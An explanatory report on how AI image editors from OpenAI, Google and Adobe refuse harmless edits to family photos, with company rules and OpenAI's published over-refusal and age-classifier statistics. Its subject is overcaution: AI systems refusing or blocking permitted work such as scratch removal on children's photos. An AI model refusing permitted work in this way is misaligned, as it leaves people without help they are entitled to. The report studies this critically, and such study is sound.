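# Refusals of Harmless Edits to Personal and Family Photos by AI Image Editors

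## How AI photo editors decide to refuse

An AI image editor takes an uploaded picture and a written instruction and returns a changed picture. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Adobe Firefly all contain one. People use them for work that retouchers used to do. BYU-Idaho's introduction to these tools, *New AI Image Models & Some Caution* (2025), lists repairing torn family prints and colouring black-and-white ones among the new uses.

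The same editors refuse some of these edits. Their makers use safeguards to prevent sexual pictures of children, fake nudes of real adults and doctored photos that deceive, but the safeguards also block some harmless requests. Refusing a harmless edit is called over-refusal, whether the cause is a broad rule or a detector's mistake.

Suppose a parent scans a scratched 1960s print of three children in swimsuits on a beach, uploads it, and types "remove the scratches". Software can stop this request at four points: the chat model, a check on the instruction, a check on the uploaded photo, and a check on the finished picture. Details differ between products, but OpenAI and Google both describe something close to this sequence.

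### From upload to finished picture

The chat model is the language model the parent is typing to, and in a product like ChatGPT it decides whether to start the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls it a first line of defence. (A system card is a company's published account of a model's risks, safeguards and test results.) OpenAI trained the chat model to decline requests that break its policies, so the parent may get a polite refusal instead of a picture. Gemini can also decline, and Google Cloud, the arm of Google that rents its models to developers, notes that it then usually replies in text that it can't make unsafe images. Developers who call an image model directly skip this stage, but their requests still go through the later checks.

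The editor then checks the instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that compares each request with company policy before the image generator receives it. A separate "safety reasoning model", trained to apply the content policies to both text and images, then checks the request again. "Remove the scratches" should pass. "Take the marks off the girl's body" asks for the same repair, but a program that screens for abuse is much more likely to flag it. A sample error message in Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* cites "sensitive words" in the prompt and suggests rephrasing.

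The beach scene is most likely to be refused when the system checks the uploaded photo. In 2025, OpenAI compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and used a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to look for new CSAM. Another classifier gave each upload one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child was meant to be labeled "child", so one toddler at the edge of a wedding photo could determine how the system handled the whole image.

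An editor also needs to read the photo and instruction together, since whether "remove" is harmless depends on what the user wants removed. OpenAI's current system includes a combined analysis aimed at "malicious edits". *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of how real editing products handle unsafe inputs, separates whether the photo contains unsafe content from what the edit is for. It classes quality improvement, brightness adjustment and cropping as neutral edits, and scratch removal surely belongs with them.

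If the request passes the input check (the screening of words and photo before editing), the generator makes a picture and the output check screens it before the parent sees anything. The output check can block a harmless request because the editor has to invent whatever the scratch destroyed. Where the scratch crossed a child's chest, the generator must fill in fabric or skin, and the check judges what it invented. According to Google Cloud's technical reference *GenerateContentResponse*, if the software detected minors in a finished picture from Gemini 2.0's image output, it overrode any laxer filter setting the customer had chosen, for every category of harm.

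An edit can fail at different stages. *VisualErase* (2026) describes an experiment that required altered celebrity photos. The researchers sent a GPT-based image service a picture of Taylor Swift with an instruction to make her unidentifiable, and the output check rejected the result. When they reworded the request to call it face de-identification, the input check rejected it under a category for public figures. The request that described the privacy measure more openly failed sooner, but two attempts with one photo can't establish a pattern.

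Repeating a request word for word can change the outcome too. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a tool that used Gemini to transform sensitive posts in a social media feed. Gemini sometimes refused lawful material such as medical imagery, but the same prompt and input could fail on one attempt and succeed on another, and retrying usually worked. The study doesn't identify the cause. The results may vary simply because an image generator typically produces a slightly different picture each time, so any output check would be applied to a different picture.

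### Why a real photo gets stricter treatment

At its 2025 launch, OpenAI's image generator could make photorealistic children from text, subject to its other safety rules, but the company barred edits of photorealistic children in uploaded pictures. The parent could therefore have asked for an old-looking snapshot of three children on a beach without uploading anything, and the result might have looked nearly identical to an edited photo.

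Unlike the children in an invented snapshot, the children in the real beach photo are actual people whom someone may recognise, and they never agreed to have a machine redraw them. OpenAI's addendum identifies a risk that, without controls, the editor could alter photographs in ways that harm the people depicted. A July 2025 OpenAI policy page, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, told users not to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. The company's general usage policies prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity.

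Software can't tell from a photograph whether the people in it consented. OpenAI addressed this in its Sora video app, which closed in April 2026, by having uploaders attest that the people in the picture had agreed (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). But an abuser can attest to that as easily as a parent can. Even an honest parent couldn't do so for the beach photo, because the children are now in their sixties or seventies, one may be dead, and the third might be a neighbour whose name nobody remembers. Taken literally, the July 2025 wording forbade repairing the photo.

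The stricter treatment of edits has extended to developers' controls. In May 2025, the developer nikonaskida reported in *No option to lower moderation for image edit* that there was a setting to relax the filters for new pictures but none for edits.

### Rule, error or breakdown

A parent can end up without a picture for three different reasons. In a refusal by rule, the system reads the photo correctly, but the company forbids the edit. In the forum thread *Uploading image in Firefly*, begun by ConsciousnessFields (2024), Adobe's staff explained that Firefly avoids generating content from images that include children. Under such a rule, a more accurate detector would only make the system refuse the beach photo more reliably.

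In a refusal by error, the system misreads the photo or the request and blocks an edit that the rules allow. In *images not meeting guidelines*, White (2025), a designer, describes uploading a plain one-colour outline of a human figure to Firefly, which refused it. Adobe staff later explained that Firefly had flagged the outline as possible nudity.

The line between mistaken and deliberate refusals isn't always clear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had tuned its age classifier to label doubtful cases "child", knowing that this would mislabel some young-looking adults. When such an adult can't retouch a selfie, the refusal is an error because the rules permit the edit, but OpenAI chose in advance to make this kind of error more common.

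The remaining cause is technical failure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) reports occasional timeouts and edits in which the model pastes parts of the original into the result. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* states that a model may return only text or stop before it has finished. A parent whose scratched photo comes back unrepaired might reasonably mistake such a failure for a refusal.

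Knowing why an edit failed would help users, since trying again makes sense after a timeout but is pointless against a firm rule. The on-screen message seldom reveals the cause. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a block may come with the stage at which it happened (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence", but not the classifier's own labels and scores. Quota, rate-limit and server failures have their own codes, so a photo app's developer can often tell a block from a technical failure. The guide advises most developers to keep the main message to end users generic. It gives no reason there, but a likely one is that a precise message would also show abusers what to change.

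Google's codes can mislead even the people who receive them. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a paying customer got a message about settings for "person/face generation", with a support code that Google's table lists under "Child". Google's reference also lists catch-all results for requests that end for a reason "not otherwise specified". In the thread *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason*, a reply attributed one such result to a filter for personal data in the uploaded image. In another thread, *Bug*, a developer got a similar code on almost every product-photo edit in one day, which looks more like a fault.

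Faults can also look like moderation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had begun answering requests for harmless edits to pictures it had generated with "Content Moderated", although users could still generate new pictures. A partial fix followed.

Adobe's users also struggle to tell why a request was refused. Adobe's staff told josepht25623216 (2026), in *firefly repeats message*, that a single warning can have several causes, most commonly a minor in the image. Adobe's help page on text prompts, *Prompts can't be processed*, recommends rewording the prompt, which doesn't help when the photo caused the refusal. Pierre34290849e836 was refused an animation of a childhood photo, found no rule against it in the published guidelines, and assumed the refusal was a bug.

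Outside researchers can't fully separate the causes either. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* counts both refusals and errors in its over-refusal score, so an error on a harmless edit raises the score just as a refusal does.

### How the mistakes trade off

A classifier usually scores how likely a photo or request is to be forbidden, and the company sets a threshold above which the item is blocked. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags as forbidden, and a false negative is a forbidden item that it doesn't flag.

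Precision and recall measure how well the classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged items that were actually forbidden. Google's machine-learning course writes it as TP/(TP+FP), where TP is the number of correct flags (true positives) and FP is the number of wrong flags (false positives). Recall is the share of forbidden items that the classifier flagged, or TP/(TP+FN), where FN is the number of forbidden items it missed (false negatives).

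The numbers below are invented. In this example, a classifier scores each of 10,000 requested edits from 0 to 1. Of those edits, 100 are abusive and 9,900 are harmless.

| Threshold | Abusive edits blocked (TP) | Abusive edits let through (FN) | Harmless edits blocked (FP) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 510 | 15% | 90% |

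Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless photos. DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification*, a chapter in a university data science textbook, says that in general, higher recall risks more false positives. In this example, the ratio of harmless edits blocked to abusive edits stopped also rises as the threshold falls. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more abusive edits and blocks 80 more harmless ones, or four for each abusive edit stopped. Going on to 0.5 stops only 10 more abusive edits and blocks 390 more harmless ones, or 39 for each. Whether that second step is still justified depends on how bad the abuse is, a question for the later section on weighing the two kinds of error.

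In the bottom row, the system lets through about 95% of harmless edits, but 85% of the requests it blocks are also harmless, because abusive requests are rare in the example. Readers need both figures to understand how the system performs.

Using several checks in a row has a similar effect to a low threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) counts a forbidden picture as caught if either the prompt check or the image check catches it, so an extra check can only raise the combined recall and the number of harmless edits blocked. If each of four checks independently blocked 2% of harmless edits, together they would block 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. If all four blocked the same edits, the total would stay at 2%.

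All these measures depend on what the classifier is meant to detect. The table is for a classifier that detects abuse. An age classifier detects children, so flagging the beach photo counts as correct and raises both precision and recall, even though the parent is refused the repair. An editor's classifier can therefore score well on age detection while the editor still refuses many harmless edits, because the scores don't count refusals by rule.

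### Which edits set off which checks

Instructions to restore or colour a photo are harmless, so the usual trigger for a refusal is the photo itself, especially if it shows a child. Damage to the photo may also matter. A volunteer expert on Adobe's forum suggested that Firefly flags blurry pictures, and got a refused family photo accepted after cropping it, removing the sepia tint and sharpening it slightly. It's impossible to say which of the three changes mattered, but the fading that makes people want a restoration might also contribute to the refusal. Children can't be the whole explanation, since Ivan_Muraviev, in *Problem with restoring old photographs*, had trouble with century-old pictures that showed none.

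The check screens the entire upload, even when the edit changes only the background. In the thread *Vertex edit_image failing with "Responsible AI practices" error message*, a developer who only wanted to put an existing image on new backgrounds received codes that Google's table assigns to sexual and prohibited content. White tried about five versions of the silhouette before Firefly accepted one, which had a solid blue background, and Adobe's staff confirmed that changing the background colour can alter the outcome.

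Requests to change clothes can use the same words as requests to remove them, and either the wording or the amount of skin in the result can trigger a refusal. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread about one of Google's image models, a developer building a virtual fitting room found that office wear and hiking clothes worked while sleepwear often failed. The cause of a refusal isn't always clear. In *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed*, sswitze1 (2025) suspected that Firefly wouldn't smooth a wrinkled shirt in a family portrait because the request involved clothing, but the reply pointed to the children in the photo.

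When an editor refuses to change a hairstyle, the face probably triggers the refusal, since the edit involves no suspect clothing. Adobe's staff list facial realism among the things their moderation flags, along with prompt wording and the presence of children. A reply to Terry_Mingle in the Google forum thread *Image generation keeps failing with ‘Content blocked’ whenever I request variations* more broadly described images of real people as sensitive content.

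Requests to animate a photo tend to face the strictest checks, presumably because the video makes a real person appear to do things that person never did. OpenAI applied "particularly strict" safeguards when Sora users animated photos of people, and stricter ones still for children and anyone who looked young. In *Reference Image*, a volunteer expert told TECHDIRECT24 (2026) that Adobe's guidelines for video differ slightly from those for still pictures. Google Cloud lists a filter for Veo, Google's video generator, that rejects content depicting children unless the developer has switched on a setting that allows people of all ages and Google has approved the project. A parent who had the scratches removed from the beach photo could therefore be refused when asking to animate the waves, because the photo shows three children.

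## What companies' published rules forbid

A company can base its rule on whether the photo shows a real face, whether it shows a child, whether the people shown consented, or what the finished picture contains. The choice affects which family photos can be edited. A ban on editing children's photos blocks the repair of the beach scene, however innocent, while a ban on sexual content allows it. OpenAI has tried all four approaches since 2022, so its history shows how they differ.

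### OpenAI's ban on faces in 2022

For part of 2022, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, rejected uploaded photos that contained realistic faces. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022), the company wanted to prevent deepfakes, which are fake pictures of people or pictures that make someone appear to have done something they didn't do. An earlier beta version had accepted faces until OpenAI removed the feature, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*.

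OpenAI reversed the rule that September. In a statement that appears in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces*, the company cited users who missed trying out hairstyles and outfits on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The ban had blocked all of these uses because it applied to any photo containing a face, regardless of the edit's purpose.

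OpenAI credited the change to better safeguards. It said it had made its filters more robust against sexual, political and violent content while also working to reduce false flags. The Decoder reported that an interim OpenAI assessment in May 2022 had found few attempts at misuse. That finding is fairly weak support for opening the feature more widely, because OpenAI only began giving larger numbers of people access in July, and a small group of early testers may behave better than the public.

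The replacement rule let users upload a picture of someone only if that person had agreed and the user held the rights to the picture. PetaPixel said it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this. In practice, the content filters probably did most of the blocking. The rights requirement also suits old family pictures badly, because the photographer, rather than the family, may own the copyright in a 1950s studio portrait.

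### The ban on editing children's photos, March 2025

OpenAI went through a narrower version of the same cycle when it built image generation into ChatGPT. It allowed users to edit photos of adults from the first day. In the system card addendum for the new generator, published on 25 March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was barring edits to photos of children "at launch" and would evaluate whether it could safely allow them later.

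This rule forbade any edit to a photo that showed a minor, even cropping, brightening or replacing a grey sky. OpenAI listed no exception for parents, for teenagers, or for photos so old that the children had grown up. ChatGPT accepted users from the age of 13, so a 15-year-old could use the editor on a photo of an adult but not on a selfie. The ban covered only photorealistic children, so users could edit a child's crayon drawing of the family.

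For photos of adults, OpenAI sought to block edits that broke its content policies, such as those on violence, hateful imagery and erotic material. It applied the same safeguards when users asked for a public figure by name. It also sought to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, so its stricter treatment of real children extended to likenesses the model could generate without an uploaded photo.

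The ban was at odds with what OpenAI's staff were saying that week. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, explained the launch policy in a personal post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that broad restrictions always feel safest and are the easiest to write, and that the people who write them rarely consider the downsides of inaction. She also objected to weighing small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases, because that undervalues how much moments of delight and connection improve people's lives.

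Some of her examples were edits to pictures of people. An earlier model had refused to make a person look heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which unintentionally implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. In a link post of 27 March, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the launch a notable relaxation of OpenAI's policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI may also have been responding to xAI's Grok 3, which then placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on AI companies in the United States to moderate less.

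Jang made an exception for minors, writing that whenever a decision involved younger users, the company "decided to play it safe" and chose tighter guardrails for people under 18. She didn't explain why the argument about everyday value shouldn't extend to photos of children. If moments of connection matter, then restoring a picture of someone's late brother at age six should count, and a ban on every edit to every child's photo would be a blanket refusal.

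The worst misuse of a child's photo is far more serious than the worst misuse of a joke about a politician, and in launch week OpenAI had little experience of how well its filters would withstand public use. These points could supply the missing argument. They would justify a temporary ban much better than a permanent one, which fits the words "at launch".

### Consent, from July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI again emphasised consent, with an explicit-consent rule on its policy page for ChatGPT and Sora. On paper, the rule was stricter for adults than the March policy, which had allowed edits to photos of them subject to content safeguards. But OpenAI introduced the page as a set of tips for complying with its general policies, so it's hard to tell whether the company meant to make a new rule or only to summarise existing ones loosely.

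Read strictly, the page required a senator's explicit consent before a user could brighten a press photo of them. Yet the user could generate a picture of the same senator from a text prompt without asking, unless the senator had filled in a form for public figures who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them. The page also didn't cover who could consent for a baby or for someone who had died. A parent would normally decide for a baby, but if the March ban still applied, the parent's consent made no difference.

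OpenAI's current general rules are looser. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using a person's likeness without consent only if viewers might mistake a fake for the real thing. A copy dated 3 October 2025 already contains the clause.

That extra condition means the policy allows most restoration work. Removing scratches from the beach photo misleads nobody about what happened there, so it is allowed even though nobody can ask the neighbour's child for permission. It is less clear whether the policy allows adding a grandmother to a photo of a wedding she didn't live to attend. She can't consent, and a great-grandchild who finds the picture in forty years might well believe she was there. The policy doesn't specify how likely or how serious the confusion has to be for an edit to be forbidden.

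The same document's rules on children concern sexualisation and exploitation. They prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", along with grooming, sextortion and any use that sexualises a child. A photo doesn't break these rules just because it includes a child. OpenAI also prohibits uses that shame or stigmatise a minor's body type or appearance, which might affect retouching. Removing a spot from a school portrait is presumably acceptable, but making a heavy child look thin could come closer to breaking this rule.

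These rules have no separate category for clothing. OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content covers undressing someone in a photo but not putting them in a different coat. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) even advertises "more believable clothing and hairstyle try-ons" from uploaded photos. If ChatGPT refuses to swap a jacket in an adult's selfie, the refusal is therefore most likely an error.

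People who try to get round a refusal may also break OpenAI's rule against "circumventing our safeguards", and the company warns that users who do so may lose access. Yet the sample code in its developer guide has apps tell blocked users to revise the prompt or the input images and try again. A parent who crops a child out of a photo to repair the rest is following that advice, but in a log of failed attempts this may look much the same as someone breaking the policy by rewording an abusive request until it passes. Users who think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly can appeal, but it isn't clear from the policy page whether they can do so over a single refused picture.

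An app that runs on OpenAI's model can also be stricter than OpenAI. The developer guide offers two levels of filtering, "auto" and "low", and has no separate setting for photos of children. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* encourages developers to add their own blocks on keywords and web addresses that people use to seek CSAM. It also asks them to send a stable identifier for each user with image edits, partly so that one user's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the developer's whole organisation. A small photo-restoration company worried about such a disruption might reasonably refuse all children's photos, and its customers would have no easy way of knowing whether the rule was the company's or OpenAI's.

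### Whether OpenAI lifted the ban on children's photos

OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it would reconsider the ban. It has neither repeated the ban nor announced its end in its main publications on image editing since then. It may have announced a change somewhere less prominent, such as ChatGPT's release notes.

The December 2025 launch post advertises edits to uploaded photos but doesn't mention children. The April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on uploaded pictures and extra evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but doesn't state whether a child's photo is acceptable. The September 2026 system card for Images 2.5 omits this too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promotes pictures grounded in real people and memories, and reports usage of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the developer models. OpenAI's current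 help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, explains that users can upload an image and describe the changes they want. It mentions that parents can control whether a teenager can edit images, but has no rule about photos of children.

The ban may still apply even though the usage policies and newer system cards don't mention it. OpenAI announced it in a system card, so its absence from the usage policies is weak evidence that it was lifted. Each new card also describes a safety system that builds on the previous one, so an old restriction could remain in force for several versions without OpenAI mentioning it again. The October 2026 entry in the usage policies' changelog refers to clearer protections for children and teenagers, but no entry mentions editing their photos.

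The best evidence that OpenAI changed its mind comes from its video generator, Sora. The company started cautiously there too, letting only some users upload pictures of real people because of the potential for misuse, as it explained in a late 2024 letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website. On 23 March 2026 it opened Sora to photos of family and friends, including children. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that Sora's policies were still tighter than those for still images, because moving pictures with sound are more realistic.

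If Sora, the stricter product, accepted children's photos, it would be strange for ChatGPT to go on refusing all of them, so OpenAI has probably relaxed the rule for still pictures too. But Sora users had to attest to consent and shared videos carried watermarks, which may have made OpenAI more comfortable with children's photos there than in ChatGPT. Sora also closed about a month after the change. A parent who reads all of these documents still won't learn whether the current rules allow ChatGPT to repair the beach photo.

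### Adobe Firefly

Adobe's rule on children in Firefly videos depends on which model the user picks. Firefly offers Adobe's own video models and partner models from other companies. In the Adobe forum thread *P: Not sure why my images "violate guidelines"* (2025), a volunteer expert who posts as droopydog500 put up a notice on 19 March 2026 saying that Firefly's own models and most partner models don't accept children in keyframes, the still pictures from which the software builds a video. The exceptions were two partner models, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo. Hajar Toutsi, an Adobe community manager, gave users the same advice over the following weeks.

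A parent who wants the waves in the beach photo to move can therefore get a refusal from one Firefly model and a video from another, using the same photo and instruction. Adobe evidently doesn't regard animating a child's photo as unacceptable in itself, since it hasn't blocked the practice across Firefly. Some of the refusals may not originate with Adobe, because Google has its own restrictions on children in videos from Veo, one of the partner models that don't accept children's photos in Firefly.

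Runway describes its duty to children as protecting them from abuse. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that protecting children from sexual exploitation is among Runway's deepest commitments, and that the company closely follows principles from Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. OpenAI also worked with Thorn's tools and recommendations in March 2025, when it barred all edits to children's photos. The two companies adopted opposite rules on harmless pictures of children, which suggests that working with Thorn doesn't by itself commit a company to a ban.

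It's less clear whether Adobe's rule covers still edits, because the forum answers conflict. In October 2025 a respondent signing as Sam told a user that Firefly "will not use any image containing a child". Two weeks later droopydog500 described the restriction as a limitation of the model that turns images into video. Both accounts rule out animating the beach photo, but only Sam's rules out repairing it.

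The broader account has more support. Adobe's staff gave much the same answer as Sam in 2024, and the reply to sswitze1 about the wrinkled shirt, which was clearly a still edit, also attributed the refusal to the children in the photo. But Sam was writing in a thread mostly about video and may have been imprecise. Forum replies are also a poor substitute for a written policy, because the people who post them are often explaining a refusal after the fact and may be guessing at the cause.

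### Google

Google's best-documented rule for family photos barred edits to people's faces and bodies, whatever their age. Magic Editor is the generative editing tool in Google Photos. Android Authority's *Google Photos' Magic Editor will refuse to make these edits* lists error messages found in the app's code around the time of the Pixel 8, which Google released in 2023. According to these messages, the tool couldn't edit faces or parts of people, ID cards or receipts, or very large selections. When the site's staff tried to edit faces in an earlier version of the app, Google already blocked the edits but showed only a generic error.

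Unlike OpenAI's and Adobe's rules, this one applied only to the part of the picture that the user had selected, so a child elsewhere in the frame didn't block the edit. A parent restoring the photo could have removed a scratch from the sky above the beach but not one that ran across a child's face. That would be a sensible compromise for many family photos, though the faces are usually what people most want to save. A developer could also enforce the rule without estimating anyone's age, which avoids the problem of young-looking adults.

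The code is about three years old, and Google may have changed the rule since. It shows what the software would refuse, which isn't quite the same as a published policy.

Google handles the question for developers through settings and approval. Requiring approval before a Veo project can depict children lets Google judge a business once instead of judging each photo. This favours companies that can apply, and an individual parent has to rely on an app's maker having done so. The override in Gemini 2.0's image output also applied when a minor was involved, but it tightened the filters without banning the edit outright.

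### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the beach photo. It covers OpenAI, Adobe and some of Google's products. It leaves out Google's Gemini app and the editors from Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Apple and Samsung, which may have rules too. The date column notes when a rule is old and its current status is uncertain.

| Company and product | Rule | What it turns on | Date | Effect on the beach photo |
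|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all products | No use of a likeness without consent where it could confuse authenticity | Consent and deception | In force since 20 November 2026; same clause by October 2025 | Repair allowed |
| OpenAI, all products | No sexualisation or exploitation of anyone under 18 | A minor, combined with abusive content | In force since 20 November 2026 | Repair allowed |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT and Sora | No edits to images of real people without their explicit consent | Consent | 22 July 2025; absent from the current usage policies | Repair forbidden unless everyone shown agrees |
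| OpenAI, ChatGPT image editing | No edits to uploaded photos of photorealistic children | A minor | 25 March 2025; present status uncertain, probably relaxed | Repair forbidden if the rule still stands |
| Adobe Firefly video, Adobe's own models and most partner models | No children in keyframes | A minor | Forum notice of 19 March 2026 | Animation forbidden |
| Adobe Firefly video, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo | Children allowed in keyframes | No bar on minors as such | Forum notice of 19 March 2026 | Animation allowed |
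| Adobe Firefly, still pictures | No use of images that contain children, according to some forum answers | A minor | 2024 and October 2025; answers conflict | Repair probably forbidden |
| Google Photos, Magic Editor | No edits to faces or parts of people | A real face or body, at any age | App code from about 2023, via Android Authority; may have changed | Repair allowed except where a scratch crosses a person |
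| Google Cloud, Veo for developers | No children unless the developer selects the all-ages setting and Google approves the project | A minor, and Google's approval | Start date not established | Animation allowed only in approved projects |

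## What companies have measured about their own refusals

OpenAI published its most detailed figures on refusals in March 2025, in the addendum that announced the ban on editing children's photos. OpenAI has since replaced the image generator they describe, but neither of its two 2026 system cards for image editors gives as much detail about harmless requests. The addendum gives scores for the whole system's refusals and separate scores for the classifier that looked for children in uploaded photos.

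### The refusal scores of March 2025

OpenAI tested the generator on three sets of requests. For the first, it recruited red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system break its rules, and turned thousands of their conversations into a test it could rerun automatically. For the second, it used software to generate thousands of conversations that tested each part of the content policy, some with uploaded images. The third consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real-world use.

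OpenAI gave each set two scores. "not_unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the company's policies, and "not_overrefuse" is the share in which it did not refuse a request that the policies allowed. A perfect system would get 1 on both. OpenAI ran the tests with only the input and output filters switched on, then again with the chat model also able to refuse. It also broke down the red-team results by type of risk.

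| Test set | Examples | Not unsafe, filters only | Not unsafe, filters and chat model | Not over-refused, filters only | Not over-refused, filters and chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team, all risks | Thousands | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red team, all risks | Thousands | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| "Real-world" text prompts | Not given | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
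| Erotic content, human | 364 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Erotic content, automated | 927 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Violence, abuse and hate, human | 1,266 | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |
| Violence, abuse and hate, automated | 1,627 | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| Illicit instructions, human | 25 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Illicit instructions, automated | 309 | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.948 |

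On the human red team's conversations, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of permitted requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. Per 1,000 requests, that is 16 fewer unsafe outcomes and 85 more wrongful refusals, or about five wrongful refusals for each unsafe outcome avoided. The tradeoff was worse on the automated set, with 6 fewer unsafe outcomes and 69 more wrongful refusals.

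The chat model may have refused so much because of how OpenAI trained it. Its refusals came from general safety training, whereas the monitor that screens finished pictures was built specifically to reason about OpenAI's content policies. A model trained to be cautious about a topic in conversation could easily apply the same caution to pictures, where the policy was looser.

These ratios are rough because OpenAI didn't specify what it divided by. The 14.4% is most naturally read as a share of permitted requests. But the breakdown by risk lists a single number of examples for both scores, so OpenAI may have averaged over all requests, including forbidden ones. In that case, the rate for permitted requests was higher. If half the requests were forbidden, for example, it would be 28.8%.

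Neither red-team set much resembles the requests a family would make. People and programs wrote these conversations to test the limits of the rules, so even the permitted ones were probably borderline. A request to brighten a wedding photo should have fared better than the 14.4% figure suggests, unless the photo itself triggered a check.

The "real-world" set seems closer to ordinary use, and there the full system wrongly refused only 0.7% of requests. But the set contained only text, so the photo checks had nothing to examine, and the 0.7% is weak evidence of how often the system would refuse a parent uploading the beach photo. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports stricter thresholds for nudity and suggestive content on image uploads than on text prompts, and still tighter moderation for uploads that included people. Sora is a different product, but the 2025 editor's child classifier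 was based on Sora's.

OpenAI described that set as representative of production traffic, yet the full system's unsafe rate on it was 6.8%, more than twice the rate on the human red team's deliberate attacks. A rate of about one forbidden picture per 15 ordinary requests would be surprising. OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories, so the set probably contained a larger share of risky requests than ordinary traffic does.

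Of the three risk areas, erotic content is the most relevant to a photo of children in swimsuits. On the human set, the filters alone wrongly refused 8.8% of erotic-content requests, and adding the chat model raised that to 11.6%. For violence, abuse and hate, the chat model raised the rate much more, from 8.3% to 20.5%. So the filters caused most of the wrongful refusals for erotic content, and a more relaxed chat model would have helped only a little. OpenAI did not report these scores for child safety, or report edits separately from new pictures.

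### How often the classifier mistook adults for children

The three-label classifier that enforced the ban tended to choose "child" in doubtful cases. OpenAI tested it on close to 4,000 images. About half were photorealistic pictures of people, and the rest were drawings or other non-photorealistic pictures.

The addendum gives only precision and recall, but these are enough to estimate how many adults the classifier got wrong. The test included 1,113 photorealistic children. Recall was 0.97, so the classifier identified about 1,080 of them and missed about 33. Precision was 0.80, so those 1,080 were 80% of the images it labelled "child". It therefore applied the label to about 1,350 images, about 270 of which showed no real child.

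Some of the 270 images wrongly labelled "child" showed adults. The test included 919 photorealistic adults, and with recall of 0.776 the classifier labelled about 713 correctly and missed about 206. Each missed adult was labelled either "child" or "no photorealistic person". OpenAI also reported recall of 0.99 for detecting real people of any age in 2,033 photos, so the classifier missed only about 20 people altogether. Even if all 20 were adults, it labelled at least 186 adults as children, or between 20% and 22% of the adults in the test. The other 64 to 84 wrong "child" labels must have gone to drawings and similar images.

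Mistakes on roughly one adult in five would mean many refused selfies. The effect on a photo service depends on who is in its customers' pictures. As an invented example, suppose people upload 1,000 photos for harmless edits, 800 showing only adults and 200 including at least one child, and the classifier makes mistakes at the rates OpenAI measured.

| Photo | Uploads | Labelled "child" | Not labelled "child" |
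|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 800 | 162–179 | 621–638 |
| At least one child | 200 | 194 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 356–373 | 627–644 |

If the editor refused every photo labeled "child", it would refuse more than a third of the photos, and 45% to 48% of those refused would show only adults. In OpenAI's test, 20% of the "child" labels were wrong. The share is higher in this example because it has four times as many photos of adults as photos of children, which gives the classifier more chances to mistake an adult for a child. OpenAI's test had more children than adults.

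The test photos may have been harder to classify than ordinary ones, in which case the example exaggerates the problem. OpenAI didn't explain how it chose them, and many could have shown people close to 18. Results for the Sora classifier give some reason to think so. In December 2024, OpenAI tested it on 1,370 realistic pictures of adults, and it labelled 36 of them, or 2.6%, as children. At that rate, the 800 adult photos would produce only about 21 wrong labels. (The accuracy figure printed beside the Sora counts for adults, 99.28%, doesn't match them and seems to belong to another row.)

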